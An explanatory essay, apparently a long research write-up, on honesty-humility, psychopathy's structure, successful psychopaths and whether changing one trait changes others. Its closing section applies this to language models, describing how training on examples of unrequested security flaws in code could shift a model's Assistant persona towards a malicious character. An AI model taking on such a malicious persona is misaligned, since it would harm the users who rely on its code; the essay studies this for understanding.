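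People high in honesty-humility have low rates of lying, but some still seem to lie. Thielmann (2023) points out in *Cheating to benefit others* that honesty-humility might matter less when a lie helps someone else, since such a lie exploits nobody in the usual sense. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* used a die roll in which reporting a four gave equal outcomes, while reporting a one or a two paid the participant least. The tenth of participants with the highest honesty-humility reported slightly too many fours and only a little over half of the expected ones and twos. A third of them would have reported one of those two numbers if all had been honest, so about 16% of the group seem to have lied. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that some of them were avoiding an unfair result for themselves rather than trying to get as much as possible.

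### Cheating at university

Academic cheating has higher stakes than cheating on a die roll and more obvious victims, since honest students lose out. Most of the evidence comes from students' own reports. Reinhardt and colleagues asked 311 German students whether they had ever done any of 39 things, such as copying in an exam or inventing a medical excuse to get an extension. Students lower in honesty-humility admitted to more of them. Adding students' learning goals, such as wanting to understand the material or to avoid looking incompetent, did not improve the prediction, except for a wish to get by with little work.

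The order of the questions could have inflated the correlation. The students went through the whole list of misdeeds before they rated their own honesty, and someone who has just ticked fifteen kinds of cheating would find it awkward to claim high standards.

*The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a systematic review from 2026, found only four studies on the dark traits and dishonesty in general. Two linked the dark traits to lying more often and feeling better about it. In one, people higher in the dark traits also found lying less mentally demanding. In another, the standardized effect of Machiavellianism on cheating was .65 for men and .69 for women.

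Such effects are about four times the size of Machiavellianism's correlation with selfish play in games. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first are effects in a model with other variables and the second is a plain correlation. Some of the gap could be real, since a record of cheating over several years is a more reliable measure than a single game. But when students describe both their character and their cheating, those who are frank about one are likely to be frank about the other, so their answers can correlate even if the frank students cheat no more than the rest.

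### Would a dishonest person admit it?

Honesty-humility scores predict lying even though they are based on people's own accounts of how honest they are. The scores could not do this if every liar claimed to be honest, so many dishonest people must answer fairly accurately. In an anonymous study nobody rewards them for looking good, and they may not regard flattery or greed as something to hide. The scores may even understate the link between the trait and lying, because scrupulous people are more likely to admit to small faults.

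These results apply only when people have no reason to fake. In the experiments that Heck and colleagues reanalysed, people prepared to lie scored roughly 0.6 standard deviations lower on honesty-humility than everyone else, on average, an estimate based on the odds ratio. The job applicants that Anglim and colleagues studied seem to have inflated their scores by at least that much. If dishonest applicants inflate their scores by 0.6 standard deviations more than honest ones do, the questionnaire will no longer distinguish between them. No study described here measured whether they do, but it is plausible that dishonest people who want a job would exaggerate more.

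Lie scales are the traditional remedy for faking, but they don't seem to work. Hilbig and colleagues found that neither lie scales nor scales for impression management (deliberately presenting oneself in a good light) were related to actual lying. An employer who rejects applicants with high lie-scale scores would therefore be no more likely to reject liars than honest applicants. The finding also weakens the earlier attempt to rule out faking as an explanation of the general factor of personality, which relied on a lie scale.

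Asking acquaintances to rate an applicant would avoid the applicant's exaggeration, but *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports* (2024) found only 24 studies that compared observers' ratings of dark traits with self-ratings. Acquaintances may also be poor judges of someone who deceives them.

A third approach is to disguise the test. In *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, Navas, Fernández-del-Río and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026) embedded five questions in a science fiction story about a new employee at a space base whose security has been compromised. The 395 Spanish workers chose what to do at each point, and those who made darker choices tended to have lower honesty-humility and more misconduct at work. But the workers reported the misconduct themselves, and they had little reason to fake their answers because they had volunteered through a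 research website. To show that such a game identifies people who would lie on a questionnaire, researchers would have to give it to real job applicants and then record who cheats.

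## Does psychopathy itself hold together?

Studies of the dark triad give each person a single psychopathy score, but the term covers a combination of traits. *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy* (Patrick, 2010) describes the modern concept as persistent deviant behaviour together with emotional and interpersonal detachment. These don't always occur together, since some people break rules constantly and feel terrible about it, while others are cold and manipulative but never get into trouble. If psychopathy is a set of loosely related tendencies, a total score won't show which of them a person has, and perhaps only some of them are part of what the dark traits share.

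### Hare's checklist

The most widely used clinical measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed mainly for prisoners. A trained assessor interviews the person at length, reads their criminal and institutional files, and gives the person a score of 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items. The maximum total is 40, and assessors typically call someone a psychopath at 30 or above, according to *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*.

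Two people can both score 30 and have quite different characters. Someone with zero on five items and full marks on the other 15 scores exactly 30. If another person has the same pattern but their five zeros are on different items, the two share only ten features. *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy* also describes convincing evidence that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so the cut-off isn't a natural boundary and "a psychopath" is strictly a misnomer.

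Hare's items form two factors. The interpersonal and affective factor includes superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, callousness and lack of remorse. The lifestyle factor includes impulsiveness, irresponsibility, juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record. *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network* (Miller and Lynam, 2011) puts the correlation between the two factors at about .50, so they share about a quarter of their variance. People high on the lifestyle factor tend to be more distressed than average, while those high on the interpersonal and affective factor are about as anxious as other people or slightly less so.

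Later researchers split each factor in two, which gives four facets. *Comparison between the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised and the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality* reports these correlations among Spanish prisoners:

| | Affective | Lifestyle | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (grandiose, manipulative) | .59 | .46 | .29 |
| Affective (callous, remorseless) | | .36 | .34 |
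| Lifestyle (impulsive, irresponsible) | | | .64 |

All six correlations are positive, but a single factor would also make three products of pairs of correlations equal. The products are .59 × .64 = .38, .46 × .34 = .16 and .29 × .36 = .10, so one factor describes these prisoners poorly. Two correlated factors describe them much better, and the same figures imply a latent correlation of about .59 between the two factors. Many researchers place a general psychopathy factor above these two, but that one correlation is then the only evidence for it. The general factor of personality above stability and plasticity had the same weakness.

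Questionnaires can make psychopathy look far more unified. In *The Role of Psychopathy in Subtypes of Aggression and Gun Violence*, the latent correlation between the interpersonal and antisocial facets was .93, compared with a plain correlation of .29 among the Spanish prisoners. Random error explains only part of the gap. If the prisoners' scores on both facets had a reliability of .70, correcting for it would raise the .29 to .41. Prisoners may also differ less in antisocial behaviour than other people do, which would weaken its correlation with the interpersonal facet. And on a questionnaire, people who admit to enjoying scamming others are probably also willing to admit to breaking rules.

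Psychologists also disagree about whether crime belongs in the definition. A three-factor version of the checklist leaves out nearly all the items about criminality, on the view that crime is a consequence of psychopathy and not a part of it. Psychopathy predicts arrest better than the other dark triad traits do, but if a psychopathy score counts past offences, this is partly because people who have offended before tend to offend again, whatever their personality.

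### Two factors that barely correlate

Scott Lilienfeld and Brian Andrews designed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory for people outside prison. It focuses on personality and includes little about crime. The revised version has 154 statements and eight scales, seven of which form two broad factors.

Fearless dominance combines social influence, fearlessness and immunity to stress. *The association between interoception and psychopathic traits* quotes one of its statements, "I feel sure of myself when I'm around other people". Self-centred impulsivity combines exploiting others, blaming them for one's problems, rebelliousness and a failure to plan ahead. The eighth scale, coldheartedness, belongs to neither factor, and many studies leave it out. Miller and Lynam find the omission unfortunate because coldheartedness is central to most traditional descriptions of a psychopath.

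When they pooled the published results, covering 14,618 people for this comparison, fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity correlated at only .05. If scores follow bell curves, about 12% of the most impulsive tenth of people are also in the boldest tenth, compared with 10% if the factors were unrelated. The two factors also have very different correlations with other measures:

| | Fearless dominance | Self-centred impulsivity |
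|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | -.35 | .25 |
| Extraversion | .50 | -.11 |
| Agreeableness | -.10 | -.49 |
| Conscientiousness | .00 | -.51 |
| Empathy | -.09 | -.23 |
| Aggression | -.04 | .42 |
| Antisocial behaviour | .12 | .36 |
| Narcissism | .37 | .23 |
| Other psychopathy measures | .16 | .51 |

A total score hides these differences. It correlates at .02 with anxiety because the calm that goes with fearless dominance cancels out the nervousness that goes with self-centred impulsivity, so someone with a high total could be unusually relaxed or unusually anxious. The total correlates at .32 with antisocial behaviour, slightly less than self-centred impulsivity does alone, so including fearless dominance doesn't help to predict antisocial behaviour.

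The distinction between the two factors is fairly robust. *Evaluating the Structure of Psychopathic Personality Traits* combined data from more than 18,000 people and found general support for it, although some earlier studies had not. But the two factors do not closely match Hare's. Miller and Lynam found a correlation of only .23 between fearless dominance and measures of Hare's interpersonal and affective factor, and a weaker one with the checklist itself, although researchers sometimes describe fearless dominance as a questionnaire version of that factor.

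### Boldness, meanness and disinhibition

In *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*, Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) tried to reconcile the competing descriptions by dividing psychopathy into boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness is a capacity to stay calm under threat, recover quickly from stress and deal confidently with people. It closely resembles fearless dominance. Meanness covers callousness, contempt for others and a readiness to exploit them. Disinhibition means weak self-restraint, hostility and trouble controlling one's emotions.

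Meanness should be the part of psychopathy closest to the dark factor (D), since both involve gaining at other people's expense. In Stefanek and colleagues' Polish sample, meanness was much more closely related to low honesty-humility than boldness was. Disinhibition is only loosely related to D.

Bold people tend to have low anxiety, and disinhibited people tend to have problems such as aggression and drug use. In *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network* (2019), Sleep, Weiss and colleagues combined many studies and found that meanness and disinhibition were clearly related to such problems, whereas boldness was only slightly related to them and was mostly a sign of good adjustment. They also had difficulty distinguishing meanness from disinhibition, so the evidence may support two parts rather than three.

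The correlations among the three scales are hard to explain by a single underlying trait. In *As Far as the Eye Can See*, which tested 104 people, meanness correlated at .43 with boldness and .53 with disinhibition, but boldness and disinhibition correlated at only .14. The one-factor calculation used for the dark triad then gives meanness a squared loading of (.43 × .53) / .14 = 1.63, above the maximum possible value of 1. With so few people, this could be chance, since a true correlation of .23 between boldness and disinhibition would remove the problem. But a German study, *Reliability and Validity of the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality*, found that meanness correlated at .19 with boldness and .36 with disinhibition, while boldness and disinhibition correlated at -.16. A single factor can't produce that pattern, because if it made both traits rise with meanness, it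 would also make them rise with each other.

So meanness is related to both boldness and disinhibition, but those two have little to do with each other. This helps explain why D accounted for nearly all the common variance in Moshagen and colleagues' psychopathy statements. A questionnaire with many statements about boldness could hardly have given that result. D may account for almost all of psychopathy, but only if "psychopathy" mostly means meanness and disinhibition.

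### Does boldness belong?

Miller and Lynam think fearless dominance is mostly stable extraversion. People high in it are cheerful, sociable and hard to upset, and resemble happy people with high self-esteem more than they resemble psychopaths. Fearless dominance barely predicts harm to others and correlates weakly with most other measures of psychopathy. Miller and Lynam would at most use it as an additional label, to distinguish bold psychopaths from anxious ones.

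Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues (2012) reply in *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* that this comes close to circular reasoning. If psychopathy is maladaptive by definition, any part of it that goes with good adjustment is automatically suspect. They compare psychopathy to hypomania, an abnormally elevated mood that can bring energy and confidence. Confidence is usually healthy, but nobody would leave it out of a description of hypomania for that reason.

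Both sides appeal to Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose book *The Mask of Sanity* shaped the modern idea of the psychopath. Cleckley described patients who were charming, free of nervousness and apparently intelligent, but who lied, felt no remorse and repeatedly ruined their own lives. Miller and Lynam point out that Cleckley distinguished psychopathy from 11 other conditions and that a healthy, successful personality wasn't among them. They suggest it never occurred to him that anyone would confuse the two. This seems wrong, because Lilienfeld and colleagues quote him as writing that the typical psychopath "looks like the real thing" and seems to have robust mental health.

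Miller and Lynam have a better argument, that fearless dominance can be a mask only if it hides something. It is almost unrelated to self-centred impulsivity, so in most bold people it hides nothing. Lilienfeld and colleagues accept that boldness alone doesn't make anyone a psychopath. They regard psychopathy as a configuration of separate traits, in which boldness leads to full psychopathy only when combined with meanness, disinhibition or both.

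To show that this configuration exists, they cite a 2004 study by Hicks and colleagues that sorted psychopathic prisoners into two groups. The emotionally stable group scored 0.88 standard deviations higher on fearless dominance than the aggressive group. But Hicks and colleagues sorted the prisoners with the same personality questionnaire that supplied the estimate of fearless dominance, so a large difference was almost inevitable. A later study of offenders with antisocial personality disorder is a little better, because Poythress and Hall could compare the groups on social influence, a trait not used to form them. The difference was 0.55 standard deviations. Both studies confirm that some psychopathic prisoners are bold, but neither shows that boldness contributes to the harm they do.

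Lilienfeld and colleagues also object that Miller and Lynam overlooked a questionnaire, the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale-II, whose interpersonal and affective factor correlates at .53 with fearless dominance. They attribute the discrepancy to differences in the questionnaires' content. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale correlates at .31 with boldness, while Levenson's psychopathy questionnaire correlates at -.01. This explanation is convincing, but it means neither result can settle the dispute, because boldness will correlate with psychopathy only on questionnaires whose designers thought it was part of psychopathy. Both sides also have their own measures to defend, since Lilienfeld co-created the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and Lynam and Miller helped develop a rival.

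Boldness does have some links to harm. In a study of offenders, fearless dominance correlated at .26 with planned, unprovoked aggression. Across six studies, people high in fearless dominance also startled slightly less when threatened (a correlation of -.17), which fits the theory that psychopaths lack fear. Both effects are small, and low fear isn't a vice in some jobs, such as firefighting.

If psychopathy is a configuration of traits, boldness should change how the other traits affect behaviour, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a mean and impulsive person who is also bold might deceive more people before anyone becomes suspicious. Lilienfeld and colleagues acknowledge that published tests have found no interaction between fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity for any of the personality, diagnostic or physiological measures examined. Interactions are hard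 to detect, and those studies did not test whether bold exploiters are better at winning strangers' trust, which is where boldness should matter most. Until someone finds such an effect, though, psychopathy looks like separate traits that occasionally occur together. Whether to call that combination "psychopathy" is largely a matter of naming, as Lilienfeld and colleagues partly concede.

### The successful psychopath

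Boldness is the part of psychopathy that matters most to the popular idea that psychopaths do well in business and politics. *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader* (Palmen, 2021) describes a theory behind this idea, in which the qualities companies look for in talented leaders outwardly resemble certain features of psychopathy. A selection panel may see a lack of fear as courage and a lack of remorse as toughness.

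There are three main explanations of how a psychopath could be successful. Successful psychopaths may have a milder form of the same condition. They may have the full condition but also something that compensates for it, such as strong self-control. Or they may have a different mix of traits, with plenty of boldness and less disinhibition.

Vergauwe, Hofmans and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, tested these explanations in samples of 178 and 668 leaders. Each leader described their own psychopathic traits, and a subordinate rated the leader's performance and charisma. If a mild form is best, ratings should peak at moderate levels of psychopathy. If another trait compensates, psychopathy should do less damage in leaders who have that trait. Vergauwe and colleagues found little support for either pattern, but different psychopathic traits had consistently different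 effects, as the third explanation predicts. Compensation is still possible, because such effects are hard to detect even with several hundred pairs.

Self-control does seem to be part of successful psychopathy. Miller and Lynam cite a 2010 study in which psychologists and lawyers rated the personalities of successful psychopaths. The successful psychopaths differed from criminal ones mainly in being more conscientious. Raters also described them as dishonest, immodest and unsympathetic as well as bold, which supports Miller and Lynam's point that someone high only in fearless dominance is a confident person rather than a successful psychopath.

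The best-known evidence that boldness helps leaders comes from another 2012 study by Lilienfeld and colleagues, on the 42 US presidents up to George W. Bush. Experts on each president had rated his personality, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate his psychopathic traits. Presidents higher in fearless dominance got better marks from historians for overall performance, persuasiveness and handling of crises. Impulsive and antisocial traits were mostly unrelated to performance, though some were associated with impeachment resolutions and with tolerating unethical subordinates. But the experts already knew how each presidency had turned out, and may have rated successful presidents as bolder than they were.

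In ordinary organisations, psychopathy has a small overall effect on leadership. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. They were also moderately worse at transformational leadership, which means inspiring people and helping them develop. If the correlation with becoming a leader were .10, for example, about 53% of people above average in psychopathy would be above average in their tendency to become leaders, compared with 50% by chance. Landay and colleagues conclude that worries about psychopathic bosses may be overblown.

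A weak correlation between the total psychopathy score and an outcome could hide stronger effects of its parts. Suppose boldness correlates at .20 with becoming a leader, self-centred impulsivity correlates at -.10, and the two are unrelated to each other. Their total would then correlate at (.20 - .10) / √2, or about .07. If organizations promoted bold people and avoided impulsive ones, someone looking only at the total score would see a slight preference for psychopaths.

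The results also differed by gender. Men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly more effective as leaders, while women with stronger tendencies were less effective and about as likely as other women to become leaders. Landay and Harms, in a summary for general readers, call this a double standard, in which people tolerate or even reward behaviour in men that they punish in women. That is plausible because effectiveness was based on job performance ratings (Iowa State University, 2018), which partly reflect what raters expect of men and women. But men and women with the same traits might also behave differently, and the ratings can't rule that out.

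Landay and colleagues also found small but consistent curved relationships. Landay and Harms suggest that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may be ideal, because boldness helps a leader make hard decisions when others are afraid. If that explanation is right, the benefit comes from the boldness, and a bold leader would do even better without the meanness.

### Charm and competence as evidence

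A calm and capable manner is, at most, weak evidence that a person is callous. In the German sample, boldness and meanness had a slight positive correlation (.19). At that correlation, about 60% of people in the top quarter for boldness would be above average in meanness.

The same goes for competence. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a study by Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) of corporate professionals in leadership training. Those who scored higher on Hare's checklist got worse ratings for teamwork and management style, but better ones for communication, creativity and strategic thinking. An interviewer would see the communication skills within an hour, but the problems with teamwork and management might take months to discover.

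Some people also fake warmth. Mindwise's *The Mask of Sanity*, in which researchers summarize their own work, reports that leaders with psychopathic characteristics can manipulate how subordinates see them by displaying emotions they don't feel. Good conduct is therefore most informative when a callous person would have little reason to imitate it.

Suppose 10% of managers are callous (all figures here are invented). In front of their own boss, 80% of the callous managers and 90% of the others treat staff considerately. Seeing a manager be considerate there lowers the probability that they are callous only from 10% to about 9%. Now suppose nobody important is watching, and the employee is about to leave and can do nothing for the manager. If 20% of callous managers and 80% of the others are considerate in that situation, the same behaviour lowers the probability from 10% to about 3%.

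## If a person became more honest, would their other traits improve?

If honesty correlates with kindness, an honest stranger is more likely than average to be kind. It doesn't follow that the stranger would become kinder by becoming more honest. Typing is a standard illustration of the difference. Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but anyone who tries to type faster than usual makes more. In figures invented for the purpose:

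| Typist | Usual speed (words per minute) | Errors per 100 words at usual speed | Errors per 100 words when going 10 words per minute faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 40 | 6 | 8 |
| Office worker | 60 | 4 | 6 |
| Professional | 80 | 2 | 4 |

Among the three typists, the faster ones make fewer errors, one fewer for every extra 10 words per minute, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But when any one of them speeds up by hurrying, they get careless and make two more errors for every extra 10 words per minute.

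Honesty might work the same way. A good upbringing could make some people both more honest and kinder than others, but an adult who decides to stop telling white lies might hurt more feelings than before. Nearly all the correlations between good traits come from comparing different people, so they can't rule out this possibility.

### When a change would carry over

McGrath's data imply a correlation of about .48 between honesty and kindness. The table shows how much a person's kindness would change if their honesty rose by one standard deviation, under several causal explanations of that correlation. It assumes that any common disposition affects both traits equally.

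| Why the traits correlate | What changed | Expected rise in kindness (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| One disposition affects both | The disposition | 1.00 |
| One disposition affects both | Something that affects only honesty | 0 |
| Honesty makes people kinder | Honesty | .48 |
| Kindness makes people more honest | Something that affects only honesty | 0 |

Someone who starts to care more about other people might become both more honest and kinder. But an accountant who stops falsifying expenses because a new employer checks every receipt behaves more honestly without having any reason to become kinder.

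So even if a single disposition lies behind the good traits, the effect on a person's other traits depends on whether the thing that made them more honest also changed that disposition. Predicting that effect from the correlation of .48 would be right in only one of the four cases.

### What twins can show

Twin studies help separate the causes of differences between people. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait, genes probably affect it. *The nature and nurture of HEXACO personality trait differences* (Kandler, Richter and Zapko-Willmes, 2019) reports on 573 pairs of German twins and some of their relatives. Honesty-humility correlated at .455 between identical twins and .218 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a rough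 estimate that genes account for 47% of the variance in honesty-humility.

That is enough to explain all the similarity between identical twins, so the home they shared explains little. The remaining differences come from experiences that only one twin had and from random error in the questionnaire. Veselka, Schermer and colleagues found the same division for all six HEXACO traits in 1,186 pairs of British twins (*A Behavioral Genetic Study of Relationships Between Humor Styles*). Spouses also resemble each other in honesty-humility, and Kandler and colleagues attribute this to their circumstances, partly to a shared social background and partly to effects specific to spouses.

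These figures describe one trait at a time. To predict whether a change in one trait would carry over to another, researchers need to know whether the same genes or the same experiences affect both. Suppose genes and individual experiences each account for half the variance in honesty and half the variance in patience, and the two traits correlate at .30. The genetic influences on the two traits might correlate at .60 and the influences of experience at zero, since .5 × .60 + .5 × 0 = .30. Or both might correlate at .30. A person's genes don't change when they become more honest, so we should expect them to become more patient too only in the second case. Researchers can test this by checking whether the more honest of two identical twins also tends to be more patient.

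*A Behavioral Genetic Study of the Dark Triad of Personality and Moral Development* (Campbell, Schermer, Villani and colleagues, 2009) examined how the dark triad relates to moral reasoning in 154 identical and 82 fraternal twin pairs. The twins read short moral dilemmas and chose the considerations that mattered most to them. Those higher in Machiavellianism or psychopathy gave slightly more weight to personal interest (correlations of .20 and .14).

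Experiences that differed between twins in a pair did not produce this link. Their effects on self-interested reasoning correlated at -.14 with their effects on Machiavellianism and at -.07 with their effects on psychopathy, and neither correlation was clearly different from zero. Campbell and colleagues attribute the link to the home that twins share, but when they analysed self-interested reasoning by itself, they found no effect of the shared home. If the shared home doesn't affect self-interested reasoning, it can't explain the link. The study had too few fraternal pairs to show much about where the link comes from.

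Other twin results suggest a larger role for genes. Campbell and colleagues cite a study in which genetic influences explained most of the correlations between the dark triad and the Big Five. *Beyond the Big Five* compared the dark triad with traits mostly outside the Big Five in 456 pairs of twins. Genes and individual experiences explained most of the correlations, although the shared home played a part for Machiavellianism. Campbell and colleagues also drew their twins from a sample of 456 pairs, so the two studies may well include the same people and shouldn't count as independent.

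Some twin studies have also tested whether genes and experiences affect the parts of a broad trait through a single underlying trait. In a common-pathway model they do, and the underlying trait affects its parts in fixed proportions. If inherited differences in agreeableness affect modesty and sympathy equally, so will differences that come from experience. In an independent-pathway model, genes and experiences can affect the parts in different proportions. *How genes influence personality* (Lewis and Bates, 2014) reviews three studies that tried the common-pathway model on the Big Five. It was the best model for extraversion in two of the studies, but it wasn't the best model for agreeableness in any of them.

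Lewis and Bates consider the common-pathway model too strict a test of whether a trait has a single biological basis, because it requires experiences to affect the trait through the same pathway as genes. They also note that one of the three studies used only five adjectives per trait. But a strict test is appropriate for predicting what happens when a person changes. If experiences connect the parts of agreeableness differently than genes do, an experience that makes someone more modest may increase their sympathy less than comparisons between people suggest.

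### Following the same people for years

Long-term studies seem better suited to questions about change. In a 2021 study, Zettler, Moshagen and Hilbig related the dark factor (D) to dark traits over four years, and Horsten and colleagues also found that D predicted dark traits almost four years later. But D could predict later dark traits simply because those traits are stable. If D correlates at .60 with spitefulness, and spitefulness scores correlate at .75 over four years, D will correlate at about .45 with later spitefulness without having affected it.

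The usual remedy is to control for earlier spitefulness, but random measurement error limits how well this works. Suppose the D and spitefulness questionnaires measure exactly the same trait, nobody changes in four years, and 80% of the variance in each score reflects the trait. Any two of the scores then correlate at .80. In a model that predicts later spitefulness from both earlier scores, each earlier score gets a weight of (.80 - .80²) / (1 - .80²), or .44. A researcher might conclude that D makes people more spiteful over time, when the D score only improves the prediction because it is a second measure of the same trait.

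Average levels of Machiavellianism and psychopathy tend to decline between early adulthood and middle age, while narcissism stays about the same. This would fit a decline in D reasonably well, since much of narcissism lies outside D, but it would also fit separate declines in Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A better test would be to measure the same people many times and check whether someone who is more honest than usual for them in one year is also kinder than usual for them in that year or the next.

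### Do corrupt societies produce darker people?

If some condition in society raises D, changing that condition should affect all the dark traits together. Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025), in *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, looked for such conditions. They combined figures for corruption, income inequality, poverty and homicide from 2000 to 2004 into an index for each country and US state, and compared it with the D scores of people who had taken a short version of the questionnaire online. They had scores for 1,791,542 people in 183 countries and 144,576 in the 50 states.

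D was higher in countries and states where conditions had been worse. Dolan (2025), in *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals*, describes the effects as small, and somewhat stronger among younger people and in individualist societies. The University of Copenhagen's *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality* calls the relation moderate and quotes Zettler's explanation that people who see others break rules without consequences learn to think of themselves first.

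That explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The study used conditions from about 20 years earlier so that personality could not have caused them. However, countries that were corrupt in 2000 are mostly still corrupt, and selfish people may have helped keep them that way. The participants were also volunteers interested in personality tests, and nobody knows how long they had lived where they were.

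More careless answers in one country could also make it look slightly darker than others, because most people score low on D and random answers raise the average. If a country's true average is 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 10% of participants answer at random and average 3, its score rises to 2.28.

There were many exceptions. According to BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science*, Zambia had a low D score despite poor conditions, and Singapore a high one despite good conditions. Research by Peter Jonason, also described in the article, is harder to reconcile with a single core. Across 49 countries, he and his coauthors found that narcissism was higher where corruption and gender inequality were greater, but psychopathy and Machiavellianism were unrelated to such problems. In an earlier study, they had linked narcissism to a comfortable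 childhood, Machiavellianism to a privileged but unstable one, and psychopathy to a harsh one. If these results hold up, no single improvement in children's lives would reduce all three traits.

Conduct seems to differ between societies. Jonathan Schulz and colleagues had people in different countries roll a die in private for money, and reported more dishonesty where corruption was more common. But Schulz also found that people in Morocco and the United States were about equally willing to cooperate. Moroccans cooperated less because they were less likely to expect fairness from the other person. A Moroccan participant might therefore become more cooperative by coming to trust people, without caring about them any more.

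### Practising kindness

The most direct evidence on whether improving one trait improves others comes from attempts to change people's traits. Nathan Hudson, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, gives students weekly challenges, small tasks typical of a trait they would like to have more of. In *You Have to Follow Through* (2018), Hudson and colleagues tracked 377 students for 15 weeks. Students who did more of the things typical of a trait increased more in that trait, but merely accepting challenges did not predict any change.

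Hudson later asked whether these tasks also affect traits they weren't designed for. As SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* describes, more than 460 students did tasks aimed at the Big Five and rated their own Big Five and dark triad traits every week for four months. The agreeableness tasks included asking a stranger about themselves and giving to charity money the student would normally have spent on themselves. Only the agreeableness tasks were associated with a drop in all three dark triad traits, which are Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

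Students high in dark traits wanted to be more agreeable, but most did not want to change their narcissism or psychopathy, and most wanted to become more Machiavellian. The dark traits fell even in students who had said they wanted to increase them, which makes it less likely that students simply reported the changes they had hoped for.

It doesn't rule out other ways that self-report could skew the results. A student who has just given money to charity may feel like a generous person and find it awkward to agree that payback should be "quick and nasty", even if they would treat an enemy no differently. Students also received tasks based on which traits they wanted to change, and those who chose to work on agreeableness may differ from those who chose another trait. Comparing the tasks therefore gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups would.

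Even if the dark traits did drop, the increase in agreeableness may not have caused it. SMU reports that the agreeableness tasks reduced the dark traits "above and beyond any changes in agreeableness". If the tasks worked only by making students more agreeable, controlling for agreeableness should have removed the effect, except for any remainder due to measurement error. Giving money away is practice in being both agreeable and less selfish, so the tasks may have trained both directly. That would be useful to someone who wants to improve, but it wouldn't show that improving one trait by itself improves others.

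Looking at which answers changed can help show whether a whole trait changed or only one of its narrower parts. If charity tasks changed only a student's answers about generosity, for example, it would be misleading to say that the student had become more agreeable overall. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* uses a statistical method to distinguish these two kinds of change.

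The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 207 studies of clinical treatment, which lasted 24 weeks on average. Patients became less neurotic and, to a lesser extent, more extraverted. If treatment raised a general factor of personality, agreeableness and conscientiousness should have improved noticeably too. But therapists mostly aim to relieve distress, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if they tried to make people more honest.

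Hudson's weekly ratings cover four months in which students were doing the tasks, so they can't show how much of the change lasts after people stop. Some traits may also be easier to change than others. In SMU's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation*, Hudson suggests that people can become more conscientious through mechanical acts, such as using a calendar, whether or not they want to change. Honesty might be similar, since people can keep accurate records without much enthusiasm, but someone who became more honest this way might not become kinder.

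None of these interventions aimed to make people more honest. In the closest experiment, described in *Humility reduces anger and promotes more benign interpretations of conflict* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), people made to feel humble were less angry and less inclined to see hostility in ambiguous situations. The effect crosses from one HEXACO trait, honesty-humility, to another, agreeableness, but a humble mood during an experiment is very different from a lasting change in character. The experiments so far make it plausible that changing one trait also changes neighbouring traits, but the effect of honesty on kindness is almost untested.

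A proper test would randomly assign some people to practise honesty and others to practise something unrelated, such as keeping a tidy desk. Months after the practice ended, friends who didn't know which group each person was in would rate that person's kindness. The trial would have to be large. Suppose the practice raised honesty by 0.3 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of .48 between honesty and kindness came from honesty's effect on kindness. Kindness would then rise by only 0.14, and the trial would need about 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the practice instead improved a disposition behind both traits, kindness would rise by the full 0.3, and about 175 people in each group would be enough.

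## Why might a language model inherit the human pattern of traits?

Psychologists find it hard to change one trait in a person and see what happens to the others, but developers routinely change the traits of language models through training. In the first phase, pre-training, a model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, web forums and other text, most of it written by people. The model can then continue almost any document, but it isn't yet a reliable assistant. In post-training, developers use conversations between a user and an "Assistant" to adjust the model so that the Assistant's replies become more helpful, more accurate and less harmful.

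During pre-training, a language model learns to predict how stories continue, which requires predicting what their characters will do. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. An early version of a Claude model, which had only been pre-trained, continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. If people who would do this also tend to lie in other ways, a model that has learned this connection will predict the rest of the story better. Training that pushes the Assistant towards one trait might then also push it towards the other traits that tend to accompany it in people.

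### The persona selection model

Marks and his coauthors work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. On their account, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, including those of real people, fictional characters and fictional AI systems. Post-training selects one of these personas, the Assistant, and refines it. Each post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is and shifts the model towards the sorts of character who would have given the reply in that example.

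Suppose a model starts with three candidates for the Assistant's character, and developers train it on examples in which the Assistant's code contains a security flaw that nobody asked for. A competent and honest programmer produces such a flaw 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 60%. Multiplying each starting probability by these rates, and rescaling so that the total is 100%, gives the following (all the figures are invented):

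| Character | Before training | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 94% | 37% | 2% |
| Careless | 5% | 39% | 35% |
| Malicious | 1% | 24% | 63% |

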